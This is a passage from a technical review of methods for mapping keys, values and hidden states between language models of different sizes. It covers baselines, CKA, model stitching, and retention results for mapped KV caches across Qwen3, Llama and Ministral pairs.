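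Shuffling whole passages is better than shuffling single tokens because it preserves the similarity between neighbouring tokens, which raises the chance level on the fitting text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also point out that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve the groups. Passage shuffling still pairs token 500 of one passage with token 500 of another, so a positive R² on new text would suggest an effect of shared position. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which predicts brain recordings from language models, uses a circular shift for a similar purpose. The shift slides one series of measurements along the other, which breaks the pairing but keeps slow trends.

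Shuffled controls are more common in studies of a single model. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) used linear regression to predict the vectors of answer tokens from those of earlier tokens in the prompt. R² was close to 1 with the correct answers and close to 0 with shuffled ones. Both figures average the three best results over all layers and 30 components, so picking the best results can't explain the difference.

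Two models given the same text should pass the shuffling check easily. Shuffling removes the match between their input tokens as well as any other match between them, so a map that captured only token identity would also pass.

### A baseline from token and position

The most informative check is to measure how much the map improves on a baseline that predicts the target's vectors without the source model. The simplest baseline predicts each token's vector as the average of the target's vectors over all occurrences of that token in the fitting text, plus a correction for position. If the baseline had an R² of 0.60 on held-out text and the map had 0.75, the gain would be 0.15 out of a possible 0.40.

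The calibration sample is too small to build this baseline. It has about 128,000 rows, fewer than the 151,669 entries in the vocabulary, so many tokens would appear once or never. The baseline needs only the target model, so running much more text through it takes little compute. For tokens that are still rare, the prediction should move towards the overall average. A baseline built from too little text underestimates what the token explains and makes the map look better than it is.

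Subtracting one R² from the other can also mislead in the opposite direction, because the map may reproduce the token part imperfectly. It is more precise to remove each token's average from both models and regress what is left:

$$y_t - \bar{y}_{w(t)} \approx \left(x_t - \bar{x}_{w(t)}\right) W$$

Here $w(t)$ is the token at position $t$, and $\bar{x}_{w(t)}$ and $\bar{y}_{w(t)}$ are the averages of the source and target vectors for that token. In the constructed case, this regression gives an R² of zero, as it should.

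This baseline is strict because it also removes some of what the models have learned. If both models give "Paris" and "London" similar vectors, the models share a real similarity, though it has nothing to do with context. A researcher can test for it by fitting the map on part of the vocabulary and measuring R² on tokens left out of the fit. Murphy and Brostow tested 300 unseen words this way, but their test concerned word directions in the hidden state.

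### Untrained networks and unrelated layers

Both models receive the same earlier tokens as well as the same current token. Even with random weights, attention mixes earlier tokens into each hidden state. A map from an untrained 14B to the trained 32B would show how much this mixing can predict. If that map fit nearly as well as the one from the trained 14B, the source's training would add little to the fit. A high R² for a map from the trained 14B to an untrained 32B would show that even an untrained head can be predicted from the source.

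An untrained source model can't replace the token baseline, because it makes token information harder to use than a trained one does. Its random weights give related words unrelated vectors, and a matrix with 8,192 inputs can't map 151,669 such vectors to arbitrary targets.

Random weights gave very low R² between the heads of a single Llama model, but other comparisons show why the random-weight control matters. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) tests how well language models match brain recordings, and models with random weights scored above zero. On one dataset, training on simple English stories added 0.014 to the score and training on code added 0.009, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Without the control, the code models' whole score could have been mistaken for an effect of training.

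The next check compares layers at matching depths with layers far apart. If the fit relied on information that every layer holds, a source layer at the wrong depth would predict the target almost as well as one at the matching depth. In Heo and colleagues' R² grid, the high values lie along the diagonal, where depths match. Token information alone would more naturally give high values wherever both layers encode the token strongly, even at different depths. The diagonal pattern therefore suggests that the models share something that changes with depth. It isn't conclusive, because the way a model encodes a token can also change with depth. A grid of R² after removing token averages would be a better test.

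Picking the best score from a grid of layer pairs can make unrelated networks look similar, as Gröger and colleagues show using random activations. The highest score rises with the number of layer pairs, so deeper models look more alike. They correct for this by shuffling one model's samples, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and repeating the whole search. The effect should be tiny in Heo and colleagues' grid, because each regression has 128 inputs and about 128,000 rows, which puts the chance level at about 0.001.

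### R² for each direction

The R² of a head is an average over directions, weighted by variance. If $s_i$ is the target's variance along its $i$-th principal direction and $R_i^2$ is the map's R² there, then

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i s_i R_i^2}{\sum_i s_i}$$

If 3 of a head's 128 directions hold 80% of the variance and the map predicts only those 3, perfectly, the overall R² is 0.8 even though the map misses the other 125. A researcher should therefore compute R² for each direction on held-out text and look at all 128 values.

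A low R² in a direction with very little variance may not matter, because that variance might be little more than rounding error. The variances also depend on the head's arbitrary coordinates, so it again makes sense to multiply values by the target's $W_O$ first.

### How CKA differs from regression

Many comparisons of whole layers use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of regression. CKA became popular because it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts, where several other measures failed (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

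CKA fits no map. For each model, it takes the dot products between the vectors of every pair of tokens, and it measures how well the two resulting tables agree. The linear version, for centred tables $X$ and $Y$, is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the same result in both directions, unlike R².

To see how the two measures differ, we can split the source into its principal directions. Let $a_i$ be the amount of the target's variation that direction $i$ predicts, and let $s_i$ now be the source's variation along it. Then

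$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i s_i a_i}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

Regression can use a low-variance source direction as well as a high-variance one, whereas CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions. Suppose the source has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the target is a copy of the second. Then R² is 1, but CKA is 0.01.

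CKA can also be much higher than R². If the source has one coordinate with variance 10, and the target has the same coordinate plus 20 unrelated ones with variance 0.5 each, R² is 0.5 and CKA is 0.98. The 20 small coordinates make up half the target's variance but barely lower CKA.

The first kind of disagreement can be large. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that when two representations are identical except for strong, irrelevant noise in one of them, CKA falls to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or below, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the shared signal and $P$ is the number of samples.

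CKA is a poor choice for comparing value heads. Rotations and overall scaling leave it unchanged, but other invertible matrices can change it, and a head's value coordinates are arbitrary up to any invertible matrix. Two models that compute exactly the same function can therefore have a CKA below 1 for their values.

### Chance and shared input in CKA

CKA also has a chance level above zero. For two unrelated sets of vectors with $d$ uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance and $n$ samples, the chance level is about $r/(1+r)$, where $r = d/n$. With eight times as many coordinates as samples, unrelated data would have a CKA of about 0.89.

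Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling one model's samples 200 times. They set a threshold $\tau$ at the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. They then rescale the observed score $s$ to $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, or to zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. With a threshold of 0.89, a raw CKA of 0.90 becomes 0.09.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs, each made up of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 images with text. Earlier work had found that more capable language models were more similar to image models, which researchers took as evidence that networks converge as they improve. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A different score, which counts how often two models agree on a sample's nearest neighbours, still had a correlation with capability near 0.85. So the evidence that models agree on which inputs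 are close together is stronger than the evidence that they share an overall geometry.

Sample size would be less of a problem for a CKA comparison on Heo and colleagues' data. A layer's keys have 1,024 coordinates and there are about 128,000 rows, which gives a chance level of about 0.01. The problem is much greater for studies that take only one vector from each of about a thousand prompts. Other corrections exist, such as the one in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), which handles samples of both inputs and neurons. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so these corrections reduce the bias but can't fully remove it.

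Shuffling doesn't correct for shared input, which affects CKA as much as it affects regression. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of image networks on 20 pictures. Two networks with randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images. The random networks had learned nothing, but their CKA was high because both gave similar vectors to similar pictures.

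Their remedy resembles the token baseline. They computed how similar the pictures were to one another and regressed this out of each network's table of similarities. CKA fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, and the random pair was expected to be lower. With only 20 pictures, some of the remaining similarity may come from the small-sample bias.

They also ran a larger test to measure how often pairs of separately trained networks scored clearly higher than random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, every trained pair did so on the corrected score, but on ordinary CKA either none or 28% did, depending on how they randomised the weights. In the last four blocks, no more than 4% did on either score.

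For keys and values, the equivalent step would be to subtract each token's average before computing CKA.

### Why model stitching is a weak test of similarity

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher connects the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small fitted layer and measures how well the combination performs. Running the 32B on mapped keys and values is a version of this, with a connection at every layer. Several studies of image networks have found that good performance does not necessarily mean the two networks represent the same things.

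Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected small image networks at layers far apart and still got high accuracy when the sending layer was the later one. They suspected that the connecting layer was producing activations that differed from the receiving network's usual ones but gave similar results.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, traced the problem to how researchers fit the connection. They trained ten networks of each of two types, each from a different random start, and checked how often each measure picked the corresponding layer as the most similar. The last column shows how often each measure matched a layer of the convolutional network to itself.

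| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Same layer, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 96.1% | 34.8% | 100% |
| Least squares, judged by error | 92.5% | 25.2% | 100% |
| Least squares, judged by accuracy | 66.4% | 11.9% | 100% |
| Connection trained on the task | 35.3% | 10.0% | 63.8% |

When similarity was measured with connections trained for accuracy, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity argue that such training produces activations unlike any the receiving network normally has, but which still give the right answers. A least-squares connection is fitted to the receiving network's real activations, so it is less likely to do this. Heo and colleagues use this safer kind of map.

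Even so, least squares did badly on transformers, the type of network that language models use. These image transformers have 12 blocks, so a guess at the matching block would be right about 8% of the time. Using the accuracy of a least-squares connection to pick the block was hardly more reliable. If this carries over to language models, the 32B's high accuracy on a mapped cache is weak evidence about which layers correspond.

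The most striking counterexample comes from *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025), which reports successfully connecting image classifiers to networks trained on other tasks and other kinds of data, and even to clustered random noise. This likely worked because a classifier needs only enough information to tell the classes apart, which well-separated clusters can provide. A KV map fitted without the benchmark answers can't learn this shortcut, but a connection trained on the benchmark could.

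*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out a more general limitation of stitching, which tests whether the receiving network can use the activations but not whether the two networks ignore the same differences between inputs. One model might recognise an animal by its shape and another by its texture, and the stitched network could still label ordinary photographs correctly.

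The opposite also happens, when a map fits well but the target model can't use its output. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, mapped hidden states, not keys or values, from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M. R² was 0.88 after they scaled the vectors to equal length, and the cosine similarity was 0.97. They then replaced the larger model's hidden states at one layer with the mapped ones and asked it 396 questions that required several steps of reasoning:

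| Hidden states at the chosen layer | Answers containing the correct one |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 8.8% |
| Mapped | 0.3% |
| Mapped, with the length corrected | 0.8% |
| Mapped, from the wrong question | 0.5–0.6% |
| Random, with the correct length | 0.0% |
| All zeros | 0.3% |

In the first row, putting the model's own states back gave the same result as leaving the model alone, so the replacement procedure itself does no harm. States from the right question did about as badly as states from the wrong question, so the poor result with the wrong question doesn't support Zhang and Xin's interpretation that the mapped states carry information about their own question. These controls also test the replacement rather than the fit, so they don't show how much of the R² of 0.88 comes from shared tokens.

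## Running the target model on mapped keys and values

A map can fit hidden states closely and still produce states the target model can't use, as happened with the two Pythia models. The direct test of mapped keys and values is to replace the target's KV cache with them. The source model processes the prompt, and the map converts its KV cache into one with the target's layers and heads. The target then continues from the converted cache without processing the prompt itself. Retention is the target's accuracy with the converted cache divided by its accuracy with its own cache.

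The target's weights stay fixed. The target computes the keys and values for each new token and adds them to the mapped ones in the cache.

### The tokens that the target still processes

A cache alone doesn't produce a prediction. The target has to pass at least one token through all its layers, so that each head has a query and the last layer gives probabilities for the next token. Heo and colleagues don't spell out where they divide each prompt. Qu and colleagues use the same benchmarks with the same evaluation software, and they divide the prompts as follows:

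| Benchmark | Source model processes | Target model processes |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge | The passage or question, except its last token | That last token and each candidate answer |
| WinoGrande | The sentence up to the blank, with one option filled in, except the last token | That last token and the rest of the sentence |
| MMLU | Five worked examples, the question and its options, except the last token | That last token and the answer letter |
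| GSM8K | Eight worked examples and the question, except the last token | That last token and the solution it writes |
| Questions on long documents | The documents | The question |

MMLU comes closest of these to testing the cache alone, because the target processes only one token before choosing a letter. But that token still passes through all 64 layers of the 32B model, so the answer can draw on knowledge in the model's weights as well as on the cache.

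In HellaSwag, the target model processes whole candidate endings, so it can give a low score to an ending that makes little sense on its own, whatever the cache contains. In GSM8K, it writes the entire solution but has to get the problem's numbers from the mapped cache.

The perplexity test on Wikipedia text is more lenient. Heo and colleagues map the keys and values for the first 1,024 tokens of each extract and score the next 1,024 tokens, so by the end about half of the tokens each head can attend to have the target's own keys and values.

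### Results for the six pairs

The table gives results as percentages of the target's accuracy with its own cache. The average covers ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU and GSM8K. The column without GSM8K is calculated from the accuracies that Heo and colleagues list.

| Pair | Average retention | Chance-corrected average | Chance-corrected, without GSM8K | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 97.6 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
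| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 87.5 | 80.7 | 83.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 72.8 | 62.9 | 74.1 | 18.2 |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | 76.2 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 36.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | 44.2 | 14.7 | 17.6 | 3.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 41.6 | 11.1 | 13.5 | 1.6 |

Chance correction matters most for WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%. Llama 3.1 70B scores 72.45% with its own cache and 63.14% with the one mapped from the 8B. Plain retention is 63.14/72.45, or 87.1%. But a model that guessed would also have a retention of 69%, so most of that figure requires no information from the prompt. The corrected measure counts only the margin over guessing:

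$$\frac{\text{accuracy on mapped cache} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on own cache} - \text{chance}} = \frac{63.14 - 50}{72.45 - 50} = 58.5\%$$

Heo and colleagues checked this measure on a deliberately weak map from Qwen3 8B to 32B that used one source layer. With this map, the 32B model scored 48.5% on WinoGrande, slightly worse than guessing. Plain retention was still 69.2%, while corrected retention was −7.7%.

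The correction matters most for the two worst pairs. A model that guessed on every multiple-choice question and solved no maths problems would have an average retention of about 35% for Ministral 3 14B, so 44.2% and 41.6% are close to the lowest level to expect. Heo and colleagues found that a nonlinear map recovers most of the HellaSwag accuracy for these two pairs.

Even the corrected figures may be too high for HellaSwag. The two failing Ministral pairs score at chance on MMLU, yet they keep 53.2% and 39.6% of their margin on HellaSwag. The target could get part of that margin from the endings it processes itself. A researcher could measure this by giving the target a mapped cache from the wrong passage and using the resulting score as the floor instead of 25%.

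The model pairs differ most on GSM8K. The Llama pair keeps an average of 97.5% of its accuracy on PIQA, BoolQ and ARC-Easy, but only 18.2% on GSM8K, so the map would look nearly perfect if tested only on easy multiple-choice questions.

### The source model on its own

The source model could also answer the prompt itself, which needs no map because it has already processed the prompt. Retention doesn't account for this option, so each cell of the next table gives three accuracies: the source model alone, the target model on the mapped cache, and the target model on its own cache.

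| Pair | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 60.49 / 61.60 / 61.01 | 78.87 / 80.70 / 82.65 | 69.30 / 68.98 / 70.01 | 78.86 / 78.09 / 82.17 | 95.00 / 90.98 / 95.15 |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 56.83 / 57.34 / 61.01 | 75.00 / 78.67 / 82.65 | 64.88 / 63.69 / 70.01 | 75.42 / 72.74 / 82.17 | 91.66 / 65.50 / 95.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 55.03 / 56.14 / 61.77 | 79.32 / 81.03 / 85.81 | 63.14 / 63.14 / 72.45 | 64.97 / 57.78 / 78.84 | 56.10 / 14.78 / 81.12 |
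| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | 53.33 / 54.18 / 59.81 | 69.10 / 71.78 / 76.92 | 60.30 / 61.17 / 67.01 | 64.37 / 50.61 / 72.97 | 81.12 / 30.86 / 84.38 |

The accuracies come from Heo and colleagues, and the comparisons that follow are arithmetic on them. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the 14B alone reaches 97.9% of the 32B's accuracy. That is slightly more than the 97.6% for the 32B on the 14B's mapped cache. For the other three pairs the source model alone is well ahead:

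| Pair | Source alone, as % of target | Target on mapped cache, as % of target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 92.9 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 84.0 | 72.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | 90.7 | 76.2 |

HellaSwag is the best case for the map. The share of the gap between source and target that the mapped cache closes is

$$\frac{80.70 - 78.87}{82.65 - 78.87} = 48\%$$

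for Qwen3 14B to 32B. It is also 48% for the 8B to 32B, 34% for the Ministral pair and 26% for the Llama pair.

With the mapped cache, the target model scores below the source model on both MMLU and GSM8K in all four pairs. Llama 3.1 8B solves 56.10% of the GSM8K problems by itself, but the 70B solves only 14.78% when it uses the 8B's mapped cache.

The difference may partly come from how the prompt is divided. In HellaSwag the target processes the endings with its own weights, which could explain some of its advantage over the source, whereas in MMLU it processes a single token. The division can't explain everything, since the target also writes the whole GSM8K solution and still does worse than the source.

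Engineers usually switch from a small model to a large one to get better answers. On these benchmarks, switching does not improve results on average if the large model uses a mapped cache. It might still help in a long task, where the large model generates most of the text and its own keys and values eventually outnumber the mapped ones.

A faithful map would make the target behave as it does on its own cache, including on questions that only the target can answer. If the source and target already get similar scores, high retention is limited evidence of this, because a map could also achieve it by passing on the source's answers in a form the target can use. The answer to an MMLU question may well be in the source's keys and values by the end of the prompt.

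Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. The 32B scores 82.17% on MMLU with its own cache and 78.09% with the mapped one. Depending on how its mistakes overlap, between 4.1% and 39.7% of its answers could change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A researcher would have to check question by question whether the 32B with the mapped cache makes its own usual mistakes or the 14B's. Until then, the results for the best pair support calling the mapped cache usable, but they don't support calling it faithful.

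### Long conversations and speed

Heo and colleagues also tested whether errors build up when two models take turns. They used 100 conversations from CoQA, a set of linked questions about a passage, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the reference. When mapping from 14B to 32B, the gap between the 32B's scores with its own cache and with a mapped one grew by 1.7 points from the first turn to the tenth. In the other direction, the gap for the 14B grew by about 0.33 points per turn. Neither increase would seriously harm a ten-turn conversation, but the second could matter in a very long one.

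When the source was the smaller model, applying the map was 2.7 to 25 times faster than recomputing the cache. Qwen3 32B takes about seven seconds to prefill 32,768 tokens, while the 14B-to-32B map took 278 milliseconds. These times exclude delivering the finished cache to the target's serving process. When Qu and colleagues timed the complete handoff in SGLang, a program for serving language models, the same map was slower than recomputing at every length they measured, taking 2.8 times as long at 8,000 tokens.

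The two studies also have different baselines. Qwen3 32B took 1,155 milliseconds to recompute about 8,000 tokens on the eight GPUs that Heo and colleagues used, but only about 400 milliseconds on the four that Qu and colleagues used. Part of the large speedup that Heo and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from their slow prefill.

### A second test of the same map

Qu and colleagues refitted Heo and colleagues' map for five model pairs and compared it with their own narrower map from CacheBridge. For Qwen3 14B to 32B, the narrower map is an eighth the size of the original. They tested it with and without its correction for errors in the head outputs. The figures below are average retention over ten tasks, six with short prompts or reasoning and four with longer passages or documents. The averages for the original map were calculated here from their results.

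| Pair | Original map | One head per layer, uncorrected | One head per layer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 101.4 | 93.9 | 104.9 |
| Qwen3 8B to 14B | 53.1 | 55.9 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 75.7 | 37.3 | 96.2 |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | 38.9 | 83.3 | 99.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 32.9 | 90.9 | 104.9 |

The refit confirms the broad pattern, with good results for the 14B and 32B and failures for the two Ministral pairs. It also shows a failure within Qwen3, where the map from 8B to 14B kept only 9.7% of the 14B's GSM8K accuracy.

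The results differ for Ministral 3 3B to 14B, where the original map kept 32.0% of MMLU accuracy in the study by Heo and colleagues and 76.8% in the refit. Guessing alone would keep about 32%, so the two results conflict on whether this mapped cache contains anything useful for MMLU.

The narrow map kept 83% and 91% on the two Ministral pairs before any correction. It is linear, so both pairs have a usable linear map and don't need a nonlinear one. The original map could represent the narrow map exactly by setting the weights of the other heads to zero, but the original fit doesn't find this solution.

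The correction helps most for the Llama pair, whose average retention rises from 37.3% to 96.2%. Its retention on GSM8K rises from 7.8% to 93.6%. Much of the loss in the uncorrected map must therefore come from errors in the values that a small linear change can fix.

Qu and colleagues state that they used complete test sets for most tasks, but some scores look as if they come from only 64 questions. The 32B model's own score on ARC-Challenge, 54.69%, equals 35 correct answers out of 64, and a retention of 111.43% equals 39 correct answers against 35. The full ARC-Challenge set has more than a thousand questions. If the samples were this small, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about five points, and differences of a few points would mean little. A rise from 7.8% to 93.6% would still be far larger than the sampling error.

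Retention above 100% also doesn't mean that a mapped cache is better than a true one. In the study by Qu and colleagues, Qwen3 32B solved 45.26% of the GSM8K problems with its own cache, while the smaller 14B solved 96.89%. The 32B solved 95.15% in the study by Heo and colleagues, so something in Qu and colleagues' prompts or scoring probably worked against it. Qu and colleagues' map reached 131.99% of that low score, or about 60% of the problems. On questions about research papers, retention for one Ministral pair is 175%. If we count every value above 100% as 100%, the average for the corrected map falls from the published 97.94% to 95.9% on the six short tasks, and from 102.94% to 95.0% on the four with longer passages or documents.

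The source model alone is hard to beat here too. Qwen3 14B is the source for the 32B and the target in another pair, so the results include its own scores. It outscores the 32B running on the corrected mapped cache in seven of the ten tasks, though by less than a point in four of those.

Good results on single questions don't guarantee good results in conversations either. For Qwen3 8B to 14B, the corrected map kept 94.1% on the ten tasks but only 31.1% on CoQA. Retention fell to 17.7% even with a handoff just before the last question, so the problem isn't a slow build-up of errors. Qu and colleagues raised the average on CoQA to 89.1% with a map that uses all 36 source layers and has ten times as many parameters.

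In their serving system, the narrow map is faster than recomputing the cache above roughly 2,000 tokens, whereas the original map was not. At 32,000 tokens, it cuts the wait for the first new token to about a sixth of the wait with recomputing. In a simulated customer-service benchmark where the 14B model starts a task and the 32B model takes over, the agents completed 43 of 165 tasks with mapped caches and 44 with recomputed ones.

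### Giving a small model a large model's cache

A map fitted to reproduce the target's own cache can't be expected to improve the target. In *BridgeKV*, Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) have a large model process the prompt and a small one generate the answer. They instead train the map so that the small model's predictions match the large model's.

Their map combines a few neighbouring source layers for each target layer, then applies a linear transformation and a small nonlinear correction. They initialize the map with a least-squares fit to the small model's own cache. They then train it by gradient descent to match the large model's next-token probabilities, with a second loss term that keeps the mapped cache close to the small model's own. For some tasks they also train a small set of additional weights inside the small model.

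Behnam and colleagues compared this with small models fine-tuned on each task with the same number of trainable parameters. Their method outperformed these models in all 30 combinations of six model pairs and five datasets, and closed up to 80% of the gap to the large model. That gap can be small. On CoQA, for example, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scores 81.8 and the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B scores 77.2.

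This pair of models falls outside the matched-KV setting because the 8B has 128-dimensional heads and the 1B has 64-dimensional ones. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 256-token answer, the combination took 2.96 seconds, compared with 2.80 for the 1B alone and about three times as long for the 8B. Most of the time goes into writing the answer, so speed depends more on which model writes the answer than on which model reads the prompt.

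This is good evidence that a large model's keys and values contain something useful that a small model doesn't compute. But the map is nonlinear, and the training rewards useful predictions more than an accurate copy, so the result isn't evidence for a linear relation between the two caches.

*A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain with a learned map from Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 1.5B. On 116 multiple-choice questions about long texts, the 1.5B model scored 27.59% by itself and 34.48% with the 7B model's mapped cache, while the 7B model scored 45.69%. The gain is eight questions, and the 1.5B model's own score is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

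They also mapped a cache from Llama 3.1 70B to Qwen2.5 7B, which belong to different families and use different tokenizers. The Qwen model scored 44.0% on the mapped cache and 45.7% on its own, a retention of 96%. But the 70B model alone also scored 44.0%, so, as with the pairs above, the target could have retained this much by passing on what the source had already computed.

### When the source is an earlier version of the target

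Successive versions of one model allow a different test, because they have the same size and design and the new version can use the old one's cache without a map. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, tried this with four updates and compared direct reuse with a ridge map in two of them. They adapted the map to DeepSeek's models, which store part of the cache in compressed form. The task was to find one value in a long list of key-value pairs, which were entries in the text, not vectors in the cache.

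| Update and prompt length | New version, own cache | Old cache, no map | Old cache, ridge map |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2,000 tokens | 92.19 | 96.35 | 92.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 16,000 tokens | 50.52 | 65.10 | 59.38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 32,000 tokens | 25.52 | 31.25 | 40.10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 66.15 | 61.46 | 40.10 |

In the V4.1 update, the ridge map did about as well as reusing the old cache unchanged for contexts up to 8,000 tokens. It then fell behind, and at 512,000 tokens it was 21 points worse. A map fitted to bring the old cache closer to the new one can therefore make the old cache less useful. This counts against the expectation that removing the position rotation is enough to make a map work at any length, though this case differs from the Qwen3 pairs because the cache is compressed.

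The same study shows why accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness. In the V4 update, direct reuse raised accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 25.52% to 31.25%. However, of the 49 questions that the new version answered correctly with its own cache, it got 13 wrong with the old cache. It also got 24 questions right that it had missed with its own cache.

DeepSeek V4 Flash Base, which was not trained for chat, tended to repeat the question when it used its own cache, and it scored 0%. When it used the chat-trained version's cache, it answered 91.15% of the questions correctly at 2,000 tokens, with no change to its weights. The chat-trained model had already processed the prompt's instruction to return only the value. This supports the suspicion that a target using another model's cache may be relying on that model's processing of the prompt.

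To measure faithfulness more directly, Tao and colleagues compare the target's probabilities for the next token under the two caches. If $p$ and $q$ are these two sets of probabilities and $m$ is their average, the score is

$$\frac{50}{\ln 2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)\right]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is 0 when the two sets are identical and 100 when they have no token in common. Suppose the target gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with its own cache, and 0.6 and 0.4 with the other. It would choose the same token both times, and accuracy would register no change, but the score would be about 9.

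For direct reuse in the V4 update, the average score on the retrieval task rose from 2.87 at 512 tokens to 30.62 at 32,000. On ordinary web text it stayed between 3.04 and 3.64 at all lengths. A model can often predict the next word of an article from nearby words, but it can get the value in a list only from the cache. If mapped caches behave the same way, good perplexity and HellaSwag scores are weak evidence that the target can still find a particular fact in a long prompt.

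## Why some maps fail despite a good fit

The linear maps from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and from Ministral 3 3B to 8B each explain 84% of the variance in the target's keys on the calibration text, and both targets keep more than 90% of their HellaSwag accuracy. Heo and colleagues also fitted maps from the larger model to the smaller in each pair. With these maps, Ministral 3 3B kept 93% of its accuracy, but Llama 3.1 8B kept only 37%. Its score was about 29%, and guessing scores 25%.

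### Calibration R² and retention

Each downward map is a separate fit with its own R², but Heo and colleagues give only one figure per pair, which weakens this comparison. The upward maps are better evidence. The map from Qwen3 14B to 32B has a key R² of 0.79, lower than that of the Llama or Ministral pair, but it keeps 97.6% of the target's accuracy averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for Llama and 76.2% for Ministral.

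R² on the fitting text rises with the number of inputs, which partly explains why some maps fail despite a good fit. The Qwen map has 8,192 inputs per regression, the Llama map 20,480 and the Ministral map 26,624. The usual correction for ordinary least squares with independent rows would put their key R² on fresh web text at about 0.76, 0.77 and 0.74, and if the three maps fit equally well, R² can't be used to rank them.

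Across six model pairs, each mapped in both directions, calibration R² for keys had a correlation of −0.20 with HellaSwag retention. The correlation was +0.57 for attention-output cosine, which is the cosine similarity between head outputs computed from mapped keys and values and those computed from the true ones. With only twelve points, the standard 95% intervals are wide, running from −0.69 to 0.42 for R² and from −0.01 to 0.86 for the cosine, so even the cosine might have no relation to retention. The points also aren't independent, since each pair appears twice and several models appear in more than one pair.

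The cosine may also have had an advantage over R². Heo and colleagues measured the cosine on HellaSwag tokens for four of the pairs. If they did so for every pair, they computed the cosine on the test text and R² on different text.

### Where an error lands

There is still good reason to expect R² to miss something. For example, a query of (2, 0) and two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) give scores of 2 and 0, ignoring the usual scaling, and attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The table shows the effects of three errors in the mapped keys.

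| Error | Mapped keys | Attention weights | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.88, 0.12 | 1 |
| 1 in the second key's first coordinate | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 in the second key's second coordinate | (1, 0), (0, 2) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 in the first coordinate of both keys | (2, 0), (1, 1) | 0.88, 0.12 | −1 |

The query uses only the key's first coordinate, so an error in the second has no effect. An error that raises every score by the same amount also has no effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A map can therefore have a negative R² for keys and still leave attention unchanged. In a real model, RoPE rotates a constant key error by a different angle at each position, so the error cancels fully only in coordinates that RoPE barely rotates.

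If the two tokens have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head's true output is (0.88, 0.12). The harmful error changes it to (0.5, 0.5), and the cosine between the two outputs is 0.80. The cosine is 1 for the harmless errors. But the cosine does not reflect differences in the length of the outputs, and it depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the values unless one first multiplies both outputs by $W_O$.

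Heo and colleagues also measure how far the errors fall where attention is sensitive to them. For keys, they take the table of a target head's queries and find its singular vectors $v_i$, the perpendicular directions along which the queries vary, with singular values $\sigma_i$ that give the size of the queries along each. If $e$ is the error in a mapped key and a bar denotes the average over tokens, the concentration is

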